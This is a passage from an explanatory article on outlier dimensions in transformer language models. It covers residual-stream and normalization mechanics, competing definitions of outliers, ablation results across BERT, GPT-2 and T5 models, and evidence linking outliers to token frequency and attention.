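# What outlier dimensions in transformer language models encode, and how much the models depend on them

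## The residual stream, normalization and four things called outliers

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts words from the words around them. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The list has 768 numbers in Google's BERT-base, released in 2018, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3-8B. Most of these numbers are similar in size, but at a few positions, always the same ones in a given model, they can be far larger, sometimes by a factor of thousands. Researchers call these positions outlier dimensions.

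Outlier dimensions appear in both main families of language model: encoders such as BERT, which read a text in both directions and fill in masked words, and decoders such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Llama models, which read from left to right and predict the next token. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that BERT-base lost up to 44 points on standard language tasks when they zeroed 48 of its roughly 110 million parameters, all belonging to two dimensions. Zeroing two random dimensions changed almost nothing. Outlier dimensions also make it harder to store a model's numbers with fewer bits (quantization), because a handful of huge values stretch the range that those bits must cover.

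Researchers disagree about what outlier dimensions do, partly because they use "outlier" with at least four technical meanings. Telling these meanings apart requires some knowledge of how data moves through a transformer.

### Reading from and writing to the residual stream

A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block lets a token draw on information from other tokens. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the token's vector. Each one computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the old one. If $x$ is a token's vector on entering a layer, then, in the notation (slightly simplified) of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*,

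$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

where the attention term also depends on the vectors of the other tokens that the model can see from that position.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the token's starting vector (its embedding) plus everything the blocks so far have added. Its value for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The smallest GPT-2 has 24 blocks in 12 layers, so its last hidden state is the sum of 25 vectors. Whatever a block adds to dimension 138 stays there until a later block adds the negative.

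A block reads from the stream by multiplying the hidden state by a weight matrix, so every number it works with is a weighted sum over all the dimensions. It writes by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final hidden state into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability.

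This design gives a good reason to expect that no single dimension matters more than any other. Take a trained model and choose any rotation of its 768-dimensional space. Apply the rotation to everything that the embedding and the blocks write into the stream, and build the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it. Each block now receives exactly the numbers it received before, and the model makes exactly the same predictions. The hidden states, though, look completely different, since each new coordinate is a blend of all the old ones. If dimension 308 was remarkable before the rotation, it need not be afterwards, and yet the model computes the same function. Elhage and colleagues express this by saying that the residual stream has no privileged basis. (The argument leaves out normalization, which needs separate treatment.)

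*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), a follow-up, quantifies the expectation. Suppose the model represents some property of the text, such as "this is a verb", as an arbitrary direction in the space. That direction should contribute about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each of the $d$ coordinates. With 4,096 dimensions this fraction is 1/64, so a signal of size 64 should appear as around 1 in every coordinate, and hardly ever as 64 in a single one.

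Real models are far from meeting this expectation. In a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 dimensions, the same authors counted 20 to 60 dimensions in a typical layer where some value exceeded 6, a threshold well out in the tail for that model. They also measured kurtosis, which requires no threshold. It describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and it equals 3 for a bell curve. If directions were arbitrary, the numbers inside one hidden state should look like draws from a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same hidden states. A rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, so the extreme values must line up with individual coordinates. Something in the model or its training must make those coordinates special.

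### LayerNorm, RMSNorm and where they sit

Normalization is an obvious suspect, because it is the one step in the standard design that handles coordinates individually. Transformers need it to keep the size of the vectors under control during training. The original form, LayerNorm, computes the mean and standard deviation of the $d$ numbers in a single hidden state,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_j-\mu)^2},$$

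and then returns, for each dimension $j$,

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_j .$$

The model learns a weight $\gamma_j$ and a bias $\beta_j$ for each dimension. They are the same for every token in every text.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean was unnecessary and proposed a simpler operation:

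$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}.$$

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" reports experiments in which RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent, depending on the model. The Llama models use RMSNorm.

LayerNorm and RMSNorm can both treat coordinates unequally, since each dimension has its own weight $\gamma_j$. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues trained a model using RMSNorm with one shared weight for all dimensions, which has neither asymmetry, and the outliers still appeared. Normalization therefore did not create them, at least in that model. It does affect what form outliers take and what they do to the rest of the vector, and its position in the layer matters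 a good deal for both.

There are two standard positions, which Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, set side by side. Writing $F$ for either kind of block, a post-norm model such as BERT adds first and normalizes the sum, while a pre-norm model such as GPT-2 or Llama normalizes only the copy that the block reads:

$$\text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow \text{LayerNorm}(x + F(x)), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x + F(\text{LayerNorm}(x)).$$

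Pre-norm models also apply one final normalization just before the unembedding matrix. Researchers moved normalization before the block to make training more stable. Xiong and colleagues proved that in a post-norm model at the start of training, the expected gradients near the output layer are large, so training has to begin with very small steps (a "warm-up"). Their post-norm translation model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, without the warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models can skip the warm-up, and modern language models consistently normalize before the block.

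In a post-norm model, every hidden state is the output of a LayerNorm. The learned $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ therefore set the scale of dimension $j$ for every token, so it makes sense to look for outliers among those parameters. A pre-norm model never normalizes the stream itself. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the stream as the embedding plus the sum of all earlier block outputs. If an early block writes a value in the thousands, that value stays in the sum. They find that the middle blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same dimensions, so the early contribution dominates until a block near the end cancels it.

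When a later block reads such a hidden state, RMSNorm first divides every coordinate by the root mean square (RMS) of all the coordinates. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, of which 4,095 have size 1 and one has size 1,000, and ignore the learned weights. The squares add up to 1,004,095, so their mean is about 245.1 and the RMS is about 15.66. Dividing by the RMS turns the large value into about 63.9 and each of the others into about 0.064. The large value is then close to its maximum, because the squares always add up to $d$ after RMSNorm, so no coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{4096} = 64$.

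If we zero the large value and normalize again, the RMS drops to almost exactly 1, and each of the other 4,095 values comes out as 1 instead of 0.064, about 16 times larger. Removing one number therefore changes every number that the next block reads. In a post-norm model, the next block reads the altered vector as it is, and only then does LayerNorm rescale the sum of that vector and the block's output. This side effect makes it harder to infer what a dimension contains from the damage caused by removing it.

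### Four criteria, four objects

The oldest of the four definitions is about parameters. Kovaleva and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of the weights, and separately of the biases, in the LayerNorm at the end of each BERT layer. They counted a dimension as an outlier if both its weight and its bias were at least 3 standard deviations from their means in at least half of the layers. They relaxed the rule for two models, requiring only a third of the layers for BERT-large and 2 standard deviations for RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of BERT.

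A weight can also be far from the mean because it is small. In layer 11 of BERT-base, the weight of dimension 381 is 0.185, about ten standard deviations below the average of 0.817. The same dimension has the largest bias in that layer, 1.234 against an average of −0.040. Together, the two parameters make the output unusual. In a sample of Wikipedia text, the hidden states had abnormally high magnitudes at the outlier dimensions for up to 95 per cent of the tokens.

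Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found the magnitude rule too loose, because removing some of the dimensions that satisfy it does little harm. They added the condition that removing the dimension must hurt accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, at least five times more than usual. This makes the category more interesting but partly circular, because the definition now guarantees that removing an outlier dimension does damage.

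A second definition is based on how much a dimension varies. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, represent each sentence as one vector, measure the variance of every dimension over many sentences, and call a dimension an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average. They describe this as following Kovaleva and colleagues and Puccetti and colleagues, but their test uses the model's activity instead of its parameters. Across their fine-tuning tasks and random seeds (fine-tuning is further training on a specific task), they found 62 such dimensions in BERT, whereas the LayerNorm rule finds two in BERT-base. GPT-2 had only 8, but its largest variance averaged about 3,512, compared with 4.87 in BERT.

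Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, study only the last layer. They ran 50,000 Wikipedia passages through each of eight decoders and ranked the absolute values of all last-layer activations together. They count a dimension as an outlier if its median value across the passages falls in the top 1 per cent of that ranking, so it must be extreme on at least half of all inputs. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand, and most of these were not outliers in earlier layers.

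A massive activation is a single value rather than a whole dimension. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, loosely define it as any value that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. The largest in LLaMA2-7B measured 2,622 against a median of 0.2, a ratio of more than 13,000. For a short sentence, the model had at most four massive activations among about 40,000 values. All four were in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. Massive activations are common in large language models. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace their appearance to one fixed dimension in the input to a particular feed-forward block.

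These criteria can give different results. A dimension that held the value 50 on every input would be an outlier for Macocco and colleagues, provided the other values were small, but not for Rudman and colleagues, because its variance would be zero. A dimension that spikes to 2,000 on the first token and is ordinary on the next thousand has an ordinary median, so it fails the last-layer test. The results also differ in real models. Macocco and colleagues searched the last layer of their models for massive activations, using a related criterion from other researchers, and found none. Sun and colleagues compared massive activations with the "outlier features" that Tim Dettmers and colleagues had described in 2022, which are dimensions with values above 6 on more than 6 per cent of tokens and in more than a quarter of layers. None of the 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B or the 25 in LLaMA2-13B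 carried massive activations.

So when two papers report opposite results about "outliers", the first thing to check is whether they studied the same object.

The exact positions of the outlier dimensions are known for several widely used models. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, lists three dimensions with massive activations in each of GPT-2, Pythia-410m (an open research model from EleutherAI) and Llama-3-8B. BERT's dimensions are numbered from zero.

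| Model | Dimensions in total | Outlier indices | What is extreme there | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (uncased) | 768 | 308, 381 | LayerNorm weights and biases | Kovaleva and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-base | 768 | 77, 588 | LayerNorm parameters | Puccetti and colleagues |
| GPT-2 (small) | 768 | 138, 378, 447 | massive activations | Li |
| Pythia-410m | 1,024 | 130, 357, 966 | massive activations | Li |
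| LLaMA2-7B | 4,096 | 1415, 2533 | massive activations | Sun and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 788, 1384, 4062 | massive activations | Li |

The index numbers of the outlier dimensions are arbitrary. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that two published copies of BERT-base, one from Google and one from Hugging Face, have outliers in different dimensions and with different signs. Puccetti and colleagues examined a BERT-base that other researchers had trained from a different random starting point, and its outliers were at dimensions 218 and 674 in every saved checkpoint. The symmetry argument is right that nothing marks out dimension 308 in advance, but it gives no reason to expect training to settle on a few dimensions and then keep them.

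There are three broad views of why this happens. On the information view, an outlier dimension carries facts about the input, such as how common a token is or, after fine-tuning, which class a sentence belongs to. On the machinery view, outliers are working parts of the model's computation, such as a constant bias towards frequent words or a constant that steers attention, and their function is largely independent of what the text is about. On the by-product view, outliers come from how people build and train transformers, and a model could work just as well without them. The optimization algorithm Adam is a leading suspected cause because it scales the update to each weight separately.

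## What breaks when outlier dimensions are zeroed in BERT-style models and GPT-2

All three views have to account for the results of the same basic experiment, in which researchers set an outlier dimension of a trained model to zero (an ablation) and measure how much worse the model gets. Different teams have zeroed outlier dimensions in at least three ways, so their results are not directly comparable.

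### Two parameters per layer

Kovaleva and colleagues worked mainly with BERT and its relatives. They used their LayerNorm rule to pick out the outlier dimensions, which are 308 and 381 in BERT-base. They then set the chosen dimension's weight $\gamma_j$ and bias $\beta_j$ to zero in the LayerNorm at the end of each of the 12 layers, so that the dimension is exactly zero in every layer's output for every token. This changes 24 parameters for one dimension and 48 for two. They did not retrain the model. For comparison, they zeroed ordinary dimensions in the same way, both one at a time (averaging over all of them) and in groups (averaging over 1,000 random draws).

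They measured the damage with BERT's training task, hiding 15 per cent of the tokens in a set of Wikipedia articles and having the model guess them. The score is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The exponential of the cross-entropy is the perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Lower values are better for both measures.

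| Model | Outlier dimensions | Cross-entropy, intact | Most harmful outlier zeroed | All outliers zeroed | Same number of random dimensions zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 2.87 | 3.21 | 2.04 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 3.33 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 3.22 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 3.21 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
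| RoBERTa-base | 2 | 1.99 | 5.23 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

Zeroing random dimensions makes almost no difference in any of the six models. Zeroing the outliers raises BERT-base's perplexity from 10 to about 93, and RoBERTa's from about 7 to about 2,600. In Kovaleva and colleagues' table, zeroing one outlier dimension raises RoBERTa's loss from 1.99 to 5.23, a factor of 2.6, and zeroing both raises it by a factor of 3.9. Their text mistakenly attributes an increase of almost a factor of 4 to removing a single dimension, or 24 parameters.

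Sample output shows what a loss of 7.85 means in practice. Kovaleva and colleagues gave RoBERTa a passage about the film *Ghostbusters* with six words hidden. The intact model recovered four of them and made sensible guesses at the others, such as 1986 for 1984. Zeroing two random dimensions changed one answer, from "often" to "particularly". With the two outliers zeroed, the model described the film as a blend of comedy, "dinner" and horror. It also got visible words wrong, producing "{ lock" in place of "Ghostbusters". So zeroing the outliers damages the model's representation of visible words as well as removing knowledge that helps it guess hidden ones.

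### Damage task by task

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested BERT-base on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each test, always from the same random starting point, and then zeroed the dimensions. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task. The last column below gives the average drop in that replication, and the other columns are from the original.

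| Task | What the model has to judge | Intact score | 308 zeroed | 381 zeroed | Both zeroed | Both zeroed, five-run replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | 88.8 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | −53.3 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 56.8 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | −41.0 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 84.1 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | −26.1 |
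| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive | 92.5 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | −16.8 |
| QQP | whether two questions mean the same | 89.8 | −1.0 | −10.8 | −13.0 | −16.5 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 90.6 | −1.9 | −7.3 | −12.2 | −16.9 |
| RTE | as MNLI, with far less training data | 61.7 | −7.2 | −5.0 | −10.0 | −11.0 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences are paraphrases | 87.2 | −10.5 | −4.6 | −8.6 | −29.2 |

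The raw drops exaggerate the differences between tasks because guessing scores 0 on STS-B and CoLA, which use correlation, but about 33 on MNLI and about 50 on SST-2. Zeroing both dimensions removes roughly half of BERT-base's score above guessing on each of these four tasks.

Zeroing dimensions 308 and 381 hurts different tasks. In the original experiment, zeroing 308 barely affected CoLA but greatly lowered the STS-B score, while zeroing 381 did the opposite. This suggests that the two dimensions encode different things, but the five-run replication makes the difference less clear. There, zeroing 308 lowered the CoLA score by almost 10 points instead of 2. The STS-B score without 308 averaged 56.9 with a standard deviation of 17.4, so a single run could have given a very different result. Zeroing 308 was still worse for STS-B, and zeroing 381 was still worse for CoLA and MNLI. MNLI scores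 varied much less, falling from 84.5 to 58.4 with both dimensions zeroed, with a standard deviation of 3.3. Puccetti and colleagues used MNLI as their standard test from then on.

The losses are also not additive. On SST-2, zeroing the two dimensions separately lowers the score by 0.6 and 3.4 points, but zeroing both lowers it by 20.8. If each dimension held separate information about the task, we would expect a combined loss of around 4 points. Perhaps the model can rely on one dimension when the other is zeroed, or perhaps the damage compounds as the altered vectors pass through 12 layers. GLUE scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

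RoBERTa depends much more on one of its two outlier dimensions than on the other. Puccetti and colleagues found that zeroing dimension 588 cut its MNLI accuracy from 87.6 to 59.4, whereas zeroing dimension 77 only cut it to 85.5. Zeroing both cut accuracy to 44.9 and reduced the STS-B correlation from 89.1 to 5.4, so the model's similarity scores had almost no correlation with human ratings.

### What the damage depends on

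Before 2021, researchers usually found that models like BERT tolerate a lot of damage. In a blog post about their work, Kovaleva and colleagues note that one can often remove half of a model's parameters without much loss. They explain that pruning (deleting parameters to make a model smaller) had not revealed the outlier effect because the usual methods don't delete the same coordinate in every layer. Those methods delete the smallest weights, or whole attention heads that seem unimportant.

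To test whether position matters, Kovaleva and colleagues compared their ablation with one that selected parameters by size alone. They zeroed the largest weights in BERT-base's end-of-layer LayerNorms, along with the biases paired with them, regardless of layer or dimension. Then they did the same starting from the largest biases. With 48 parameters zeroed, the cross-entropy was 2.74 when they started from the largest weights, 3.42 when they started from the largest biases, and 4.53 when they zeroed dimensions 308 and 381.

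This control is weaker than it seems. Zeroing only 24 parameters, chosen by largest bias, gave 3.21, which is nearly as bad as zeroing dimension 308 (3.32) and much worse than zeroing dimension 381 (2.44). The control also overlaps with the outlier dimensions. According to the parameter values in Kovaleva and colleagues' appendix, 308 has the largest weight in layers 8 to 11, and either 308 or 381 has the largest bias in eight of the 12 layers. Selecting parameters by size therefore almost certainly includes the outlier dimensions in several layers, and part of the harm in the control probably comes from zeroing them there. This makes the evidence that position matters somewhat stronger than it looks from the numbers alone.

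The loss depends more clearly on how many layers are changed. Zeroing both dimensions in the first layer alone raised BERT-base's loss only from 2.30 to 2.33, and zeroing them in the last layer alone raised it to 2.40. Zeroing them in the last two layers raised it to 2.67, in the last six to 2.87, and in all twelve to 4.53.

The LayerNorm formula suggests a reason. If dimension 308 is zero when it leaves layer 1, the LayerNorm at the end of layer 2 adds its learned bias for that dimension, −0.678, which moves the value away from zero again. The next layer thus partly repairs the effect of zeroing the dimension in a single layer. This would also explain why zeroing the same positions in BERT's input embeddings or weight matrices made no significant difference, since LayerNorm can rebuild the outlier as long as its parameters are intact.

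Even the full 48-parameter ablation doesn't remove the outlier dimensions completely. Each BERT layer has a second LayerNorm, between the attention and feed-forward blocks, and the ablation leaves its outlier parameters at the same two positions intact. The ablation therefore zeroes the two dimensions in each layer's output, but the feed-forward blocks still receive non-zero values there. Also, the bias normally keeps these dimensions well away from zero, so some of the damage may come from giving them an unusual value rather than from losing the information they carry.

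Kovaleva and colleagues also zeroed the two dimensions before fine-tuning instead of after, and BERT-base recovered almost completely. It scored 0.7 to 2.9 points below the normal model on every task, whereas the same ablation after fine-tuning had lowered scores by 8.6 to 44.1 points. On MNLI, the drop was 1.4 points instead of 27.9.

This result gives some support to the by-product view, because it suggests the model can learn to get whatever the two dimensions supply for these tasks elsewhere, or to do without it. But GLUE is a lenient test. As the same team points out, even a BERT with random weights and no pre-training learns most GLUE tasks fairly well. Some of the recovery could also come from the zeroed parameters themselves, if fine-tuning was free to move them away from zero. The result does show that BERT-base can do these tasks without relying on dimensions 308 and 381, so the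 dependence is specific to a particular set of trained weights.

### When the dependence develops

To see when outliers form, Kovaleva and colleagues trained a BERT-medium, with eight layers and 512 dimensions, from scratch on a collection of books and saved a copy every 2,000 steps. Some LayerNorm weights and biases began to drift away from the rest at about step 50,000. By the end, one dimension, number 417, met the outlier rule, whereas the published BERT-medium has two such dimensions. The model's loss began to improve at about the same step as the drift, which could mean that the outliers help the model learn. But Puccetti and colleagues point out that the learning-rate warm-up also ended around then. The change in learning rate could have caused both the drift and the improvement.

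Puccetti and colleagues had better material, copies saved throughout the 2-million-step training of the full-size BERT-base whose outliers are dimensions 218 and 674. They fine-tuned each copy on MNLI, zeroed those two dimensions, and measured the damage, whereas the earlier experiment tracked the size of the parameters. Zeroing 218, alone or with 674, caused clear damage after step 80,000. Zeroing 674 alone did so only later in training.

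The dependence kept growing. Up to about step 1,000,000, the intact model improved to 83.5 per cent, while the same model without its outliers mostly got worse. In the second million steps, the intact model gained about one more point, and the ablated model slowly improved again, with large swings between neighbouring copies. Puccetti and colleagues gave every copy the same starting weights for fine-tuning and the pattern stayed, which rules out differences in those weights as the cause of the swings. For most of training, BERT gets better at language while becoming more dependent on a couple of coordinates. This makes it harder to argue that outliers are harmless leftovers from early training, although it does not show that the improvement needed them.

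### Images and GPT-2

Puccetti and colleagues also looked for outliers in models that don't process language. They found two candidate dimensions, 187 and 759, in a Google vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Zeroing both reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR100, a test with 100 kinds of object, from 92.5 to 84.9 per cent, while zeroing two random dimensions reduced it only to 92.4. On CIFAR10, which has ten kinds, zeroing the candidate dimensions reduced accuracy only from 98.6 to 98.5 per cent. They suggest that ten classes are easy enough to tell apart without those dimensions. They found no outliers in a protein model or a speech model, and attributed this to the models' very small vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens. That explanation fits their view that word frequency drives the effect, but the vision result is harder to explain this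 way because image patches don't come from a vocabulary.

Kovaleva and colleagues tested four language models other than BERT (ELECTRA, XLNet, BART and GPT-2) and found that zeroing a few dimensions in each was unusually damaging. GPT-2 large was the least sensitive, but zeroing six dimensions at once still increased its perplexity by a factor of more than 300, which corresponds to adding about 5.7 to the cross-entropy.

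They suggest that GPT-2 is less affected because it is much larger than the other models. Another possible reason is that they edited it differently. GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, so its layers do not end with a LayerNorm that they could edit. Instead, they zeroed the row of weights that produces the chosen dimension in the last matrix of each feed-forward block. Zeroing two LayerNorm parameters in BERT erases everything in dimension $j$ at the end of the layer, whereas zeroing the row in GPT-2 only stops the feed-forward block from adding to dimension $j$. Anything that the embedding or the attention blocks have added there stays in the residual stream.

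The GPT-2 edit also resembles zeroing rows of the weight matrices in BERT, which had no significant effect. So we cannot tell from the milder damage whether GPT-2 depends less on its outliers than BERT does. But the 300-fold increase does show that GPT-2 relies heavily on what its feed-forward blocks write into those six dimensions.

### T5 and instruction-tuned models

Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties*, extended the ablations to Google's T5, which has an encoder to process the input and a decoder to generate the output. They used a third kind of intervention, setting the normalization weight $\gamma_j$ to zero in every layer. Because T5 is pre-norm, the large value stays in the residual stream but no longer reaches the blocks whose input passes through those weights.

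The large value therefore still counts when the model calculates how much to shrink the hidden state, and the other dimensions reach the block at their usual size. Removing the value from the stream itself would change their size.

One study muted the four dimensions in each stack whose weights were most often more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, then tested the models on four GLUE tasks without fine-tuning. In T5-11B, this changed 192 of the 11 billion parameters, one for each of four dimensions in 48 layers. Average accuracy fell from 66.3 to 51.6 per cent. Guessing would score about 46 per cent, so muting these dimensions removed nearly three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. When four random dimensions were muted instead, accuracy was 65.5 per cent.

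Removing outliers hurt some T5 models much more than others, although Zhao and colleagues write that T5 models of all sizes do significantly worse without them. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 4.3 points, but T5-Base and T5-Large lost only about 1 each, and T5-Base improved by 6 points on SST-2. T5-Large was already scoring close to chance on two of the four tasks before the removal, so its scores there had little room to fall.

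The size of the outlier values does not predict how much damage zeroing them causes. Across T5-Large, T5-3B and T5-11B, which all have 24 layers in each stack, the outliers get smaller as the model gets bigger, but zeroing them does more harm. The outlier dimensions are also less consistent across layers than in BERT. In T5-11B's decoder, the most persistent outlier exceeds the threshold in only 8 of 24 layers, so it would not meet the requirement of half the layers that was used to identify BERT's dimensions 308 and 381.

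Flan-T5 is a family of T5 models with extra training to follow instructions. Here the average accuracies, in per cent, look different:

| Model | Dimensions in total | Intact | 4 outliers muted | 20 outliers muted | 100 outliers muted | 100 random dimensions muted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Small | 512 | 66.0 | 58.9 | 49.7 | too few outliers | 60.3 |
| Flan-T5-Base | 768 | 81.4 | 78.7 | 54.8 | too few outliers | 72.1 |
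| Flan-T5-Large | 1,024 | 86.1 | 85.9 | 83.9 | 49.6 | 84.1 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 2,048 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 83.3 | 50.2 | 87.0 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 4,096 | 88.3 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 83.4 | 87.7 |

In every row, zeroing outliers still does more harm than zeroing the same number of random dimensions, but the largest model is now the least affected. Flan-T5-XXL lost 1.4 points without four outliers, whereas T5-11B, with about the same number of parameters, lost 14.7. Instruction training may explain part of the difference, but this comparison can't isolate its effect because Flan-T5-XXL also has four times as many dimensions as T5-11B. Four dimensions therefore make up a much smaller share of each block's input in Flan-T5-XXL.

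Research on distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, provides some evidence without removing any dimensions from a model. Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer BERT to copy the hidden states of a BERT-base fine-tuned on SST-2. Copying only the 5 per cent of dimensions that varied most gave the small model most of the benefit of copying all of them, while copying the 5 per cent that varied least gave no benefit. In the last layer of a fine-tuned BERT-base, dimension 308 varied the most, with a standard deviation of 5.04, compared with 0.96 for the second-highest, dimension 381, and 0.58 for a typical dimension. The value in dimension 308 therefore changes a great deal from token to token, which a fixed bias could not do.

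## The information view: token frequency and position

To support the information view, researchers have to explain what the variation in a dimension like 308 corresponds to. For models that have been pre-trained but not fine-tuned, the two main proposals are the token's frequency in the training text and its position in the input.

### Values that follow token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues hid 15 per cent of the tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and compared how often BERT-base predicted each token with how often that token was the right answer. Zeroing dimensions 308 and 381 together made the model predict tokens that were common in its training data more often and rare ones less often. Zeroing 381 alone also produced more nouns and punctuation marks, while zeroing 308 alone changed little.

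This is only weak evidence, since a damaged language model may predict common words simply because they are the safest guesses, whatever the missing dimensions encoded.

For a more direct test, Puccetti and colleagues examined the hidden states of BERT-base as it processed part of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At each layer, they recorded every token's value in dimension 308. They then computed the Pearson correlation between these values and the tokens' frequencies in a corpus of books and Wikipedia text similar to BERT's training data. Pearson correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. They did the same for dimension 381 and for randomly chosen dimensions.

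Both outlier dimensions correlated with token frequency much more strongly than random dimensions did. The highest correlation was about 0.5, so a linear relation with frequency accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation in either dimension's value in any layer.

The two dimensions behave differently from layer to layer. To compare the correlations with the model's dependence on each dimension, Puccetti and colleagues zeroed that dimension's LayerNorm weight and bias in one layer at a time, then measured MNLI accuracy and the loss on hidden words. For dimension 381, the harm from zeroing rises and falls with the correlation with token frequency, as we would expect if the model used the frequency signal. The correlation is near zero in the first and last layers and peaks in layers 4 to 6, where zeroing the dimension also does the most harm.

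Dimension 308 shows the reverse. Its value follows token frequency closely in the first layers and hardly at all in the last ones, but zeroing it raises the loss most in layers 10 and 11. The late layers therefore probably use dimension 308 for something other than token frequency. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of outlier, and they found a similar pair in RoBERTa, where dimension 588 behaves roughly like 381 and dimension 77 like 308. The match is looser in RoBERTa. In layer 4, for example, zeroing 77 did more harm than zeroing 588, against the general pattern.

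The correlation also doesn't establish what the values track. A few tokens, such as "the" and the comma, make up a large share of any text. Puccetti and colleagues describe using the frequency itself rather than its logarithm, so those few tokens weigh heavily in the result. A dimension that only separated commas and "the" from everything else could correlate strongly with frequency without distinguishing a word that occurs 1,000 times from one that occurs 100,000 times. The overall trend remained when they repeated the analysis without BERT's special tokens (the classification token that opens every input and the separator token that ends each segment). But common tokens also tend to be short, serve a grammatical function and carry little information, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out such covariates.

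Fine-tuning BERT-base on MNLI lowered the highest correlation from about 0.5 to 0.3 but left a similar pattern across layers.

### Frequent tokens and attention

If later layers do use a frequency signal, attention is a likely place for them to do so. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. In each head, every token has a set of weights over the tokens it can see. The weights sum to 1, and the token receives information from each of those tokens in proportion to its weight. If we plot the weights as a grid, with a row for each token receiving information and a column for each token supplying it, a vertical bar means that nearly all tokens attend to the same one. In BERT, these bars usually appear at special tokens and punctuation marks, which are also among the most frequent tokens.

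Puccetti and colleagues drew these grids for the 12 heads of BERT-base's tenth layer, using a passage about the capitals of ancient Egypt. When they zeroed dimensions 308 and 381, the vertical bars disappeared and diagonal lines, which show tokens attending to themselves or their neighbours, became easier to see. The diagonal lines were already there, and stood out more only because the weights in each row must add up to 1.

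To check whether this held beyond one passage, they encoded 1,500 WikiText sequences, measured the average attention each token received in each head, and correlated it with the token's value in the outlier dimensions. The correlations were about zero for random dimensions and much higher on average for dimensions 308 and 381. They varied across layers in roughly the same way as the frequency results. The correlation with 308 was strong from early on and faded towards the end, while the correlation with 381 grew around layers 4 and 5 and vanished in the last layer. Some of the first and last layers had negative correlations. When the special tokens were left out, the general pattern remained but was less stable from head to head. RoBERTa gave similar results.

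This suggests a reason why ablation does so much damage. If a large value in dimension 381 helps other tokens find the separator or the full stop, then attention heads lose their usual target when the dimension is zeroed. Puccetti and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for further work. It also partly supports the machinery view, because a value that directs attention to a token is as much a control signal as a fact about the token. Correlations can't separate these two roles, since the same tokens are frequent, receive heavy attention and have large values in the outlier dimensions.

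### Retraining with different token statistics

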